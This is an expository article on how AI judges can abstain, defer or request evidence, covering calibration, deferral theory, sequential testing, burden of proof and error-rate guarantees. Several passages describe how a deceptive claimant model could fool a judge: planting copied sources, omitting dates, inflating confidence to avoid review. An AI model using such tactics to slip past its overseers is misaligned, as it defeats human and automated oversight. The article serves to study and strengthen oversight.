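# When an AI judge should abstain, defer, or demand more evidence

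## What an AI judge can do besides ruling

An AI judge is a language model that gives verdicts on claims or answers from other models or from people. Developers use AI judges to compare competing models, supply rewards for training models, and check factual claims against evidence. In the simplest setup, the judge rules on every case, but a judge that is unsure can instead give no verdict, hand the case to someone else, or ask for more evidence before ruling. Some of the interest in these options comes from AI safety researchers, who hope to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones but worry that a strong model may argue confidently for something false. A judge that rules on fewer cases may well make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool.

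Suppose two models, the claimants, disagree about which city was the capital of the Ottoman Empire in 1450. One answers Constantinople and the other Edirne. Edirne is correct, because the Ottomans did not take Constantinople until 1453, but most people would expect Constantinople. A third model, the judge, can rule by naming one of the cities. It can abstain, which means giving no verdict and not passing the case on. It can defer by passing the case to a person or another model, whose verdict then stands. When the case goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, the usual word is "escalate". Or it can demand more evidence and postpone the verdict until a search, a question or another round of argument has added something. Here, a search for the year Constantinople fell would probably be enough.

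Abstaining isn't neutral, because the claim still has a default outcome, meaning what happens to it without a verdict. Whoever sets up the judge chooses that outcome, knowingly or not. For example, an encyclopedia that prints every statement its judge has not rejected will print "Constantinople" after an abstention, while one that prints only approved statements will print neither city.

### The harm in forced verdicts

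Developers often use AI judges in place of human raters when they compare models. To validate a judge, evaluators usually collect human ratings, reduce them to one correct label per item, and count how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this procedure handles items with more than one reasonable rating. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as either toxic or harmless must still choose one. People and models make that choice differently, so the agreement rate partly measures how they break ties. In a test of five commercial models as toxicity judges, the judge ranked best by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one ranked best when the procedure allowed for several reasonable ratings.

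When an AI judge's verdict is used as a training reward, the model learns from it even if the judge was unsure. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point. The judge could not abstain and had to accept or reject each answer. With a lenient judge, the student Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. A strict judge rejected right answers when it was only slightly unsure. It gave "Rome", as capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct, but it accepted only answers above 0.98, so the student scored 0. The judge rejected eleven of the student's twelve right answers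 about capitals of former states, and the student then declined to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it could answer correctly before training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. They measured the accuracy of the rewards but did not train models on them. Yue and Vance's runs suggest that withholding the reward can do more harm than this argument implies, at least where the student can earn a reward for answering "I don't know".

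Fact-checking systems often let the judge decline to take a side. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that many researchers use as a test, allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The last two show why the judge did not take a side. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks the judge's reply and replaces a firm verdict with "not enough information" if the cited evidence does not support it.

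A judge that has the option may not use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence on file refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models could have returned "conflicting evidence" but returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. A patient with lung disease who read that verdict would not learn about the qualification that applied to them.

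### Coverage, selective risk and confidence

The vocabulary for judges that sometimes decline to rule comes from older work on classifiers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions. One gives a verdict, and the other gives 1 if the system should issue that verdict and 0 if it should abstain, usually by comparing confidence with a threshold. Confidence is the judge's estimate of the probability that its verdict is right. Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

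Suppose a judge has reached 100 verdicts, 60 of them with a confidence of at least 0.9. It is right on 57 of those 60 and on 26 of the other 40. If it rules on every case, its accuracy is 83% and its selective risk is 17%. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it rules only on the 60 cases, so coverage is 60%, accuracy rises to 95%, and selective risk falls to 5%.

The gain has a price. By withholding 40 verdicts the judge avoids 14 errors and gives up 26 correct answers. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what an error costs compared with silence, and on where the 40 cases go. If a person takes them and gets 36 right, the whole system ends with 93 right verdicts out of 100, for the price of 40 human reviews. The three confident errors remain, because nobody looks at them again. (The 5% is also only a count from these 100 cases; turning it into a guaranteed error rate for future cases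 takes further statistics.)

Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, whose shape depends on how good the confidence signal is. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two signals on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. At 60% coverage, 10% of the verdicts were wrong with one signal and more than 20% with the other.

Declining to rule more often makes a judge's remaining verdicts more accurate only if the verdicts it withholds are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges of different sizes the same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger judges declined to decide far more often, but were no more accurate when they did decide.

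### Two ways to score confidence

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8: a calibrated model gets 80 of them right. The common summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the verdicts:

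ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A perfect ECE is zero. The judge in the example achieves this if it assigns 0.95 to its 60 confident verdicts and 0.65 to the other 40, because 57 of the 60 (95%) and 26 of the 40 (65%) are correct. If it assigns 0.85 to the 40 instead, its ECE rises to 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

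A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Here are three invented judges, each with 83 right verdicts out of 100, and ECE computed with ten equal bins:

| Confidence the judge states | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on the 60 verdicts, 0.65 on the 40 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.83 on every verdict | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on every right verdict, 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The judge that always states 0.83 is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining, because any threshold either lets every verdict through or stops them all. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. The judge that states 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong separates the two perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A threshold of 0.985 would stop every error and let every right verdict through, but a developer who took its stated confidence at face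 value and set the threshold at 0.9 would let all 17 errors through.

Real models show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in small models that were answering questions rather than judging. The models' stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037) than the agreement among ten sampled answers (0.070), but it kept its ECE low by staying near the overall accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement scored twice as high on resolution, a measure of how well confidence levels sort right answers from wrong ones.

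Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that a judge can keep its ranking of answers on a new task while its probabilities become unusable. Rescaling can then repair the probabilities, but any rescaling that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. For some judges, the ranking itself is poor. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the probabilities that three Qwen3.5 judges assigned to their own verdicts. The judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts, so a confidence threshold would have discarded the better ones.

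A judge's uncertainty can also show in its behaviour. The four models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) stated nearly the same confidence whether they were right or wrong about which of two passages was more relevant. But swapping the order of the passages reversed their preference on roughly a quarter to almost half of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, they were right at least 85% of the time.

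### Debate and consultancy

Much of the evidence on misleading claimants comes from two procedures. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, which serves as the comparison, a single model argues for one answer, and experimenters typically assign it the wrong one half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with human debaters who had read a story and human judges who had not. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either stopped or demanded more evidence by accepting a small penalty for another round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped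 after a single round or straight after changing their minds. AI judges have benefited less reliably. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported that debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while most of the AI judges saw no comparable gain.

### Three reasons for doubt

A confidence of 0.6 looks the same whatever lies behind it, but the right response depends on the cause.

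The judge may lack knowledge that someone else has. In the Ottoman dispute, for example, it may not know when Constantinople fell. It then makes sense for the judge to demand more evidence or defer, and to abstain only when neither is possible or worthwhile. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation gave higher coverage than abstaining on them, while keeping the error rate at or below its target. But judges do not always detect that evidence is missing. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, their systems still decided 7% to 14% of the claims, though some of those verdicts may have come from the models' memory.

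Sometimes the question has no settled answer. If the Ottoman question did not specify a year, both claimants would have a case, since both cities served as the capital. That ambiguity is in the wording, so asking which year is meant would resolve it. When the evidence itself conflicts, as with the masks, more searching does not help because, as Xu notes, nothing was missing. The judge should abstain or, if the list of verdicts allows it, report the conflict. Deferring makes sense only if the next person has the authority to settle the matter, as an editor might. Yet Xu's panel picked a side on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and four other judges did so on 21% to 48%. When two of those judges were asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. Unsettled questions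 also make errors harder to measure. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two annotators reviewed a sample of apparent mistakes and attributed 38% of them to faulty labels or debatable cases.

The third possibility is that a claimant is misleading the judge, in which case there may be no visible doubt. The model arguing for Constantinople might quote a genuine description of the sultan's court in that city and leave out that it dates from after 1453. In the 100-verdict example, suppose skilled claimants raise the judge's confidence in six of the 14 withheld errors above 0.9. The judge now rules on 66 cases but is still right on only 57. Coverage has gone up, which looks like progress, but selective risk has risen from 5% to nearly 14%.

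This case calls for evidence that the claimant does not control, either from an independent search or from an opponent with a reason to find the omission. More argument from the same claimant is a poor substitute. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who started wrong and stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence from consultancy as from debate. Deferring helps if the next judge would not make the same mistake, but choosing a model from a different developer does not ensure this. Yue and Vance used four judges, each from a different laboratory, and when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Abstaining protects against a false claim only where the default outcome goes against the claimant, because if unjudged claims stand, a claimant with a false case only has to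 confuse the judge.

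## Decision theory: when abstaining, deferring or asking is worth its cost

The judge in the 100-verdict example ruled whenever its confidence reached 0.9, but nothing in the example justified that number. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is, how harmful abstaining is, and how much a reviewer or a search would help. The standard derivations are short, but they all assume the judge's confidence is accurate, so we should ask of each one what happens when it isn't.

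### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. A judge with confidence p expects to pay 1 − p if it rules, because that is its chance of being wrong, and c if it abstains. Ruling is at least as cheap when

1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a pattern-recognition system should abstain when its chance of error exceeds the loss from abstaining, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the judge should rule at a confidence of 0.8 or more. No other policy has a lower average loss, because this rule picks the action with the lower expected loss in each case. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves a more general version in the same way, with expected loss in place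 of the chance of error. When there are only two possible answers, confidence in the more likely one is always at least 0.5, so the judge should always rule if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

The two kinds of error often carry different losses. Suppose the loss is 10 for accepting a false claim, 2 for rejecting a true one, and 1 for abstaining. If p is now the probability that the claim is true, the average loss is 10(1 − p) for accepting and 2p for rejecting. To minimize its average loss, the judge should accept when p is at least 0.9, reject when p is at most 0.5, and abstain in between. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, which is in effect an argument for unequal thresholds like these.

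Chow's rule tolerates considerable miscalibration. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a judge with c = 0.2 only has to know whether its probability of being correct is above 0.8. It should give a verdict whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Miscalibration does harm when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, their average loss is 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining.

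Once the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold is no longer the best policy either. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes one threshold per class and reports a better trade-off between errors and abstentions on remote-sensing images. A judge that is overconfident mainly when it accepts claims could have a higher threshold for "supported" than for "refuted". (The next section covers how to set thresholds from data.) But if a claimant gets the judge to assign a false claim a probability of 0.97, a threshold high enough to make the judge abstain on that claim will also make it abstain on most true ones.

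### Deferring to someone who also makes mistakes

Chow's c is the same for every case. That may be reasonable when the judge abstains, but when it defers, the cost includes the mistakes of whoever takes over, and those vary from case to case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named the resulting problem "learning to defer". Their loss function adds up, over all cases,

(1 − s) × (loss from the model's answer) + s × (loss from the expert's answer),

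where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to Chow's.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count every wrong final answer as 1 and derive the best policy for a case x:

defer when P(model is right on x) ≤ P(expert is right on x).

If consulting the expert carries a penalty, the model should defer only when its chance of error exceeds the expert's by at least that penalty. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. The model should still answer in those cases, rather than pass them to a doctor, if the doctor is even worse at them.

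Suppose a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 10, human review adds a loss of 1.5, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. Deferring then has an expected loss of 1.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.0. Ruling with confidence p has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so the judge should rule when p is at least 0.8. If the reviewer errs 20% of the time on a harder type of case, the expected loss from deferring rises to 3.5 and the threshold drops to 0.65. A judge with a confidence of 0.7 should defer in the ordinary case and rule in the harder one. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would make it defer in both, raising its expected loss on the harder case from 3.0 to 3.5.

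Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They argue that estimating the classifier's and the expert's error rates separately and then comparing them wastes the classifier's capacity. In their illustration, a simple classifier faces two groups of cases, and an expert is perfect on the larger group. Trained alone, the classifier tries to fit both groups with one straight boundary and fits neither. Trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. For this, they use a substitute loss function that is easier to minimise than the count of errors. But according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), minimising that kind of loss over a restricted family of models can miss an error-free solution even when the family contains one.

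To decide when to defer, a judge needs accurate estimates of the reviewer's error rate and its own chance of being wrong. The reviewer's average error rate may be misleading, because the reviewer sees only the cases the judge found hard. Overconfidence in the judge is a worse problem, because it keeps cases from reaching the reviewer. In the example, consulting even a perfect reviewer carries a loss of 1.5, so a judge whose confidence is above 0.85 would not defer. A claimant who can push the judge's confidence in a false claim above 0.85 therefore avoids review.

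### Paying for evidence

A search or a question has a price too, and what it buys is the chance of a better decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory to language models that can put questions to their users:

value of a question = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now).

The model should ask only if this exceeds the loss from asking. The first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

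Return to the judge whose errors cost 10 and whose reviewer costs 2.0 in all, and give it a confidence of 0.7. A search costs 0.3 and will move its confidence to 0.95 or 0.45, with equal chance. (The average of the two is 0.7, as it must be: if the judge expected the search to raise its confidence on average, it should be more confident already.) At 0.95 the judge will rule, at an expected cost of 0.5. At 0.45 it will defer, at 2.0. Searching first therefore costs

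0.3 + ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2.0 = 1.55.

| Action at confidence 0.7 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Rule now | 3.00 |
| Defer now | 2.00 |
| Search, then rule or defer | 1.55 |

The search lowers the later losses from 2.0 to 1.25, so it would be worth doing if the search itself adds a loss of less than 0.75. A search that could move confidence only to 0.78 or 0.62 would be worth nothing, because the judge would defer either way. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. An AI agent must plan from incomplete records, a person holds the missing facts, and a program computes how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stays unknown.

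Searching before deciding is better than deferring at once only if the judge is right more than 86% of the time when the search raises its confidence to 0.95. Suppose it is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because the search turned up a page that the claimant had planted. Its verdicts then have an expected cost of 3.0 each, and searching first has an expected cost of 2.8, compared with 2.0 for deferring at once.

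The opposite failure, searching too little, is easier to overlook. A judge with a confidence of 0.99 expects to lose only 0.1 by ruling, so it will not consider a search costing 0.3 worthwhile, however much the search would reveal. Because the formula justifies a search only when the judge has enough doubt, a judge that has been convincingly deceived will rule without looking for more evidence.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues show how much the formula helps when confidence is reasonably informative. One of their tasks mixes guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the formula earned 14.14 points, against 11.49 for the best hand-tuned confidence threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike a single threshold, the formula accounts for the stakes,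 calling for more questions when an error would lose more points.

Other papers include a penalty for delay. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a model can answer from memory or look something up first, but looking something up multiplies its reward by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9 and the model would be right 80% of the time after looking, it should look whenever its chance of being right from memory is below 72%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that has sent a question to a busy person and can keep searching while it waits. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the combined value of the fee and waiting time that success would save, is greater than its cost. In the paper's solution, the agent stops searching after a certain number of failures.

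### When to stop collecting

The classic rule for stopping came from a problem in the Second World War. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of pairs, and a captain complained that an experienced officer could often see the result long before the end. The analysts Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not find a better procedure, so they took the problem to Abraham Wald.

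Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, has the investigator choose which risks of error are acceptable and collect cases until the evidence is strong enough for one side. For a judge, let α be the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim and β that of rejecting a true one. After each piece of evidence, the judge updates the ratio

Λ = P(evidence so far, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence so far, if the claim is false).

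The judge accepts the claim when the likelihood ratio Λ rises above (1 − β)/α, rejects it when Λ falls below β/(1 − α), and otherwise collects more evidence. *ConSol* (2025) calculates these limits as 18 and about 0.105 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. Suppose Λ starts at 1, and each source supporting the claim multiplies it by 3 while each source against the claim divides it by 3. Two supporting sources bring Λ to 9, so the judge collects more evidence. A third brings it to 27, so the judge accepts the claim.

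If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average. But if the three sources all copied from one page, the judge has counted the same evidence three times. Starting from even odds, it gives the claim a probability of 0.96 when the evidence supports only 0.75. A claimant can therefore push a judge over the limit by planting copies.

Wald's test can also use costs in place of fixed error rates. The judge then keeps collecting observations as long as the next one is expected to save more than it costs. In Coleman's simulation, doubling the cost of an observation from 0.2 to 0.4 narrowed the range of probabilities in which continuing is worthwhile from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54.

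Morandi (2026) used the test in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* to decide when three models had debated long enough. After each round, a judge scored how far the models agreed. On school mathematics problems, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97% accuracy. Five fixed rounds reached 99% but needed almost four times as many model calls. On multiple-choice exam questions, trial cases had shown that the judge's score was about the same whether the models agreed on a right answer or a wrong one. Λ therefore hardly moved, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds, using about twice as many model calls as the fixed procedure with no clear gain in accuracy. This failure was at least easy to see. If Morandi had assumed that agreement was informative, the test would probably have stopped early on a worthless signal.

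A judge can also consult several models in turn. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* that when the required reliability is high, two models are nearly as good as any larger set. This holds if each of the two possible answers has a model that confirms it efficiently, and the judge always consults the model suited to the answer that currently looks more likely. When each response gives little information, the best plan that fixes all the queries in advance costs four times as much as this adaptive one. The proof assumes that every model is right more than half the time, whichever answer is true. A misleading argument that fools most models breaks that assumption, and further queries then make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

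### Claimants who choose what to show

A claimant decides which evidence the judge sees, so a gap in the evidence can be informative. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision maker who depends on interested parties for information can still learn the truth. Their answer involves a sceptical judge who reads withheld evidence as unfavourable. In the Ottoman dispute, the model arguing for Constantinople quotes a description of the sultan's court without giving the description's date. A sceptical judge would assume that the model left out the date because it hurts the claim.

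Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, explains why a judge's scepticism about silence can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a claimant holds a report that grades its claim from 1 to 5. It can withhold the report but not alter it, and it wants the judge to think the grade is high. A claimant with a 5 will show the report. Silence then means 4 at best, so a claimant with a 4 will show it too, and so on down. Only a claimant with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the judge reads silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

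Scepticism about omissions is useful only under several conditions, the first of which is that someone checks quotations against their sources. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on interested parties when the burden of misreporting is high enough to deter them, but a language model can invent a quotation with almost no effort.

The judge must also know that the claimant has the evidence. Lipman describes a model by Ronald Dye in which the claimant may have none. If the claimant finds evidence half the time, and that evidence puts the probability of the claim anywhere between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, silence leads a rational judge to a probability of about 0.41. Claimants whose evidence supports a lower probability stay silent, and the judge cannot tell them from claimants who found nothing. Those who found nothing therefore get 0.41 instead of the 0.5 they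 deserve. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, likewise finds that unravelling has no force when an arbitrator cannot verify what the parties know. For AI claimants, a developer can partly remedy this by logging what the model searched for and read, and showing the log to the judge.

In another of Lipman's examples, a seller can prove whether each feature of a product is good or bad, but has time to show only one. If the seller picks any good feature, the buyer learns only that there is at least one. If the seller goes through a fixed list and shows the first good feature, the buyer also learns that everything above it is bad. A judge that can examine only one more exhibit therefore learns more if the claimants have to answer its questions in a set order.

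An opponent can make up for some of what the judge doesn't know. Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision maker needs less sophistication and prior knowledge when the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, though competition alone is not generally enough to inform a naive one. Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers. One wants high damages and names a figure. The other wants low damages and can disprove any single wrong figure. The judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second refutes it, and otherwise accepts the second lawyer's. The first lawyer tells the truth because exaggerating would let the opponent set the figure, so the judge doesn't need to know what figure would be plausible. The argument for AI debate relies on much the same hope. That hope fails if the opponent sometimes cannot refute a false claim, because exaggerating may then be worth the risk.

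Claimants also react to how the judge gathers evidence, so cheaper evidence can leave the judge worse off. In the previous calculations it never could, because the judge was free to ignore the evidence. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement studies a decision maker who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, and lower consultation costs can leave the decision maker worse off.

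### Burden of proof and the default outcome

Unravelling also requires that claimants gain by showing good evidence, which depends on the default outcome. Lipman considers a judge who can only accept or reject, and who would accept if they knew nothing about the claimant. In one stable outcome, claimants prove nothing and the judge accepts everyone. Claimants with excellent evidence have no reason to produce it, so the judge cannot treat silence as a sign of weak evidence.

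A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence stays as it is. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) shows that it can also affect what evidence the parties produce. Suppose a patient with limited evidence sues a physician for negligence. If the court is ready to find for the patient on that evidence, a physician with good records will produce them, and the court can fairly hold their absence against a physician who doesn't. If the court is inclined to dismiss the case, no physician bothers to produce records, so the court can infer nothing from their absence, and dismissal looks justified too. Both outcomes are self-sustaining, and putting the burden on the physician can select the better one.

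Demougin and Fluet also find that a judge can do without such a rule by announcing during the proceedings how it will decide if nobody adds anything. An AI judge could do the same whenever it demands more evidence. For example, it could say that the verdict will be Edirne unless the side arguing for Constantinople supplies the date of its source. One of the training experiments described later also uses a burden-of-proof rule.

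Burdens of proof also save effort. Hay and Spier (1997) argue in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a well-assigned burden reduces the information the court has to receive. But advocates can exploit a burden of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites the writer Gaskins, who complains that people increasingly argue in public as if a claim were right simply because nobody can prove it wrong.

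That style of argument works for an AI judge whenever claims it doesn't judge are treated as accepted, as in the encyclopedia that prints every statement its judge has not rejected. Abstaining on a false claim then does as much harm as accepting it, so Chow's constant c is the wrong loss to assign to abstention.

Suppose a judge needs a confidence of 0.8 to accept or reject a claim, and it gives a false claim a probability of 0.1. Without further evidence, it will reject the claim. If unjudged claims are accepted by default, the claimant only has to raise that probability above 0.2, which takes misleading evidence with a likelihood ratio (Wald's Λ) of just over 2.25. If they are rejected by default, the claimant has to raise it to 0.8, which takes a ratio of 36. Now suppose the judge needs a confidence of 0.95. If unjudged claims are rejected by default, the claimant needs a ratio of 171,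 nearly five times as much as before. If they are accepted by default, the claim is accepted without any evidence from the claimant, because the judge is no longer confident enough to reject it.

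## Statistical theory: thresholds that guarantee an error rate

Since a judge's confidence is often inaccurate, developers can test thresholds on a calibration set (cases with known answers). In the 100-verdict example, a threshold of 0.9 gave an error rate of 5% (three errors in 60 verdicts), but the judge may have been lucky with those cases. A judge that is wrong 12% of the time in the long run would make three or fewer errors in 60 verdicts about 6% of the time. Any guarantee about future cases has to allow for such luck.

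### An exact bound on the error rate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for judges that pick the better of two answers. They count a verdict as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The developer chooses two numbers: α, the highest acceptable error rate among the judge's verdicts, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The developer then runs the judge on the calibration set and, for a given threshold, counts the verdicts that pass (n) and the errors among them (k). The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, so the developer can compute an exact upper bound on the true error rate:

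upper bound = the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors in n verdicts would still have a probability of at least δ.

With three errors in 60 verdicts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 12.4%. If α is 10%, the threshold of 0.9 fails, even though only 5% of the verdicts were wrong.

This bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If a developer computed it for fifty thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, there would be fifty chances for a threshold to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv guarded against this by dividing δ among the thresholds, which makes every test stricter. Jung and colleagues instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest downwards, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed. This procedure can only select a threshold with a true error rate above α if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the probability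 of that is at most δ. Each test can therefore use the whole of δ.

The resulting theorem is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a threshold λ for which

P(the verdict matches the human majority, given a confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The theorem holds for any judge and any measure of confidence. A measure that ranks verdicts badly lowers coverage but does not break the guarantee.

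Testing has to begin at a threshold that lets through enough verdicts for the upper bound on the error rate to have a chance of meeting the target. The strictest thresholds let very few through. If a threshold of 0.999 passes only five verdicts and all five are right, the upper bound at δ = 0.05 is still 45%. A procedure that began there would stop at once, and the judge would abstain on every case.

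### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

To raise coverage, Jung and colleagues looked for a better measure of confidence than the judge's own probabilities. GPT-4-turbo's probabilities had an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.64 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings. Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge five times for each case. Each prompt contains five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose in the new case. Confidence is the average of the five probabilities for the leading answer, so it drops when the simulated annotators disagree. This method cut the ECE to 0.095 and raised the AUROC to 0.72.

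It is less clear whether the model was really simulating people. When coin flips replaced the annotators' verdicts, the ECE on AlpacaEval was 0.113 and the AUROC 0.71, so most of the gain there did not depend on what the annotators had chosen. Their real verdicts mattered more on TL;DR, a collection of online posts with competing summaries, where the ECE was 0.196 for the judge's own probabilities, 0.079 with random verdicts and 0.039 with real ones.

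The paper also extends the method to a cascade, a series of judges in which each passes its doubtful cases to the next. The cheapest judge goes first, and the developer sets its threshold as before. The second judge gets its own threshold from only those calibration cases that the first one left undecided, and so on. Three judges mean three chances for a guarantee to fail, so each receives a third of δ. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, which means it stays within α if theirs do. If the last judge is also unsure, the case gets no verdict. (*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets a similar limit for a judge that can also search.)

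For the main test on TL;DR, Jung and colleagues combined Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and set δ at 10%. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 500 calibration cases at random and measured agreement on the rest.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo rules on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with a threshold of 0.9, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
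| GPT-4-turbo with the lowest threshold that kept errors in the calibration set below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method also uses calibration cases but doesn't correct for chance variation among them. It missed the target in more than half of the runs. The cascade covered almost as many cases and met the target about as often as the choice of δ was meant to guarantee.

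On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% of cases when it ruled on all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade ruled on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of those verdicts. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo about every case once. With one simulated annotator, it cost about two thirds as much as that baseline and still ruled on 60.9% of cases.

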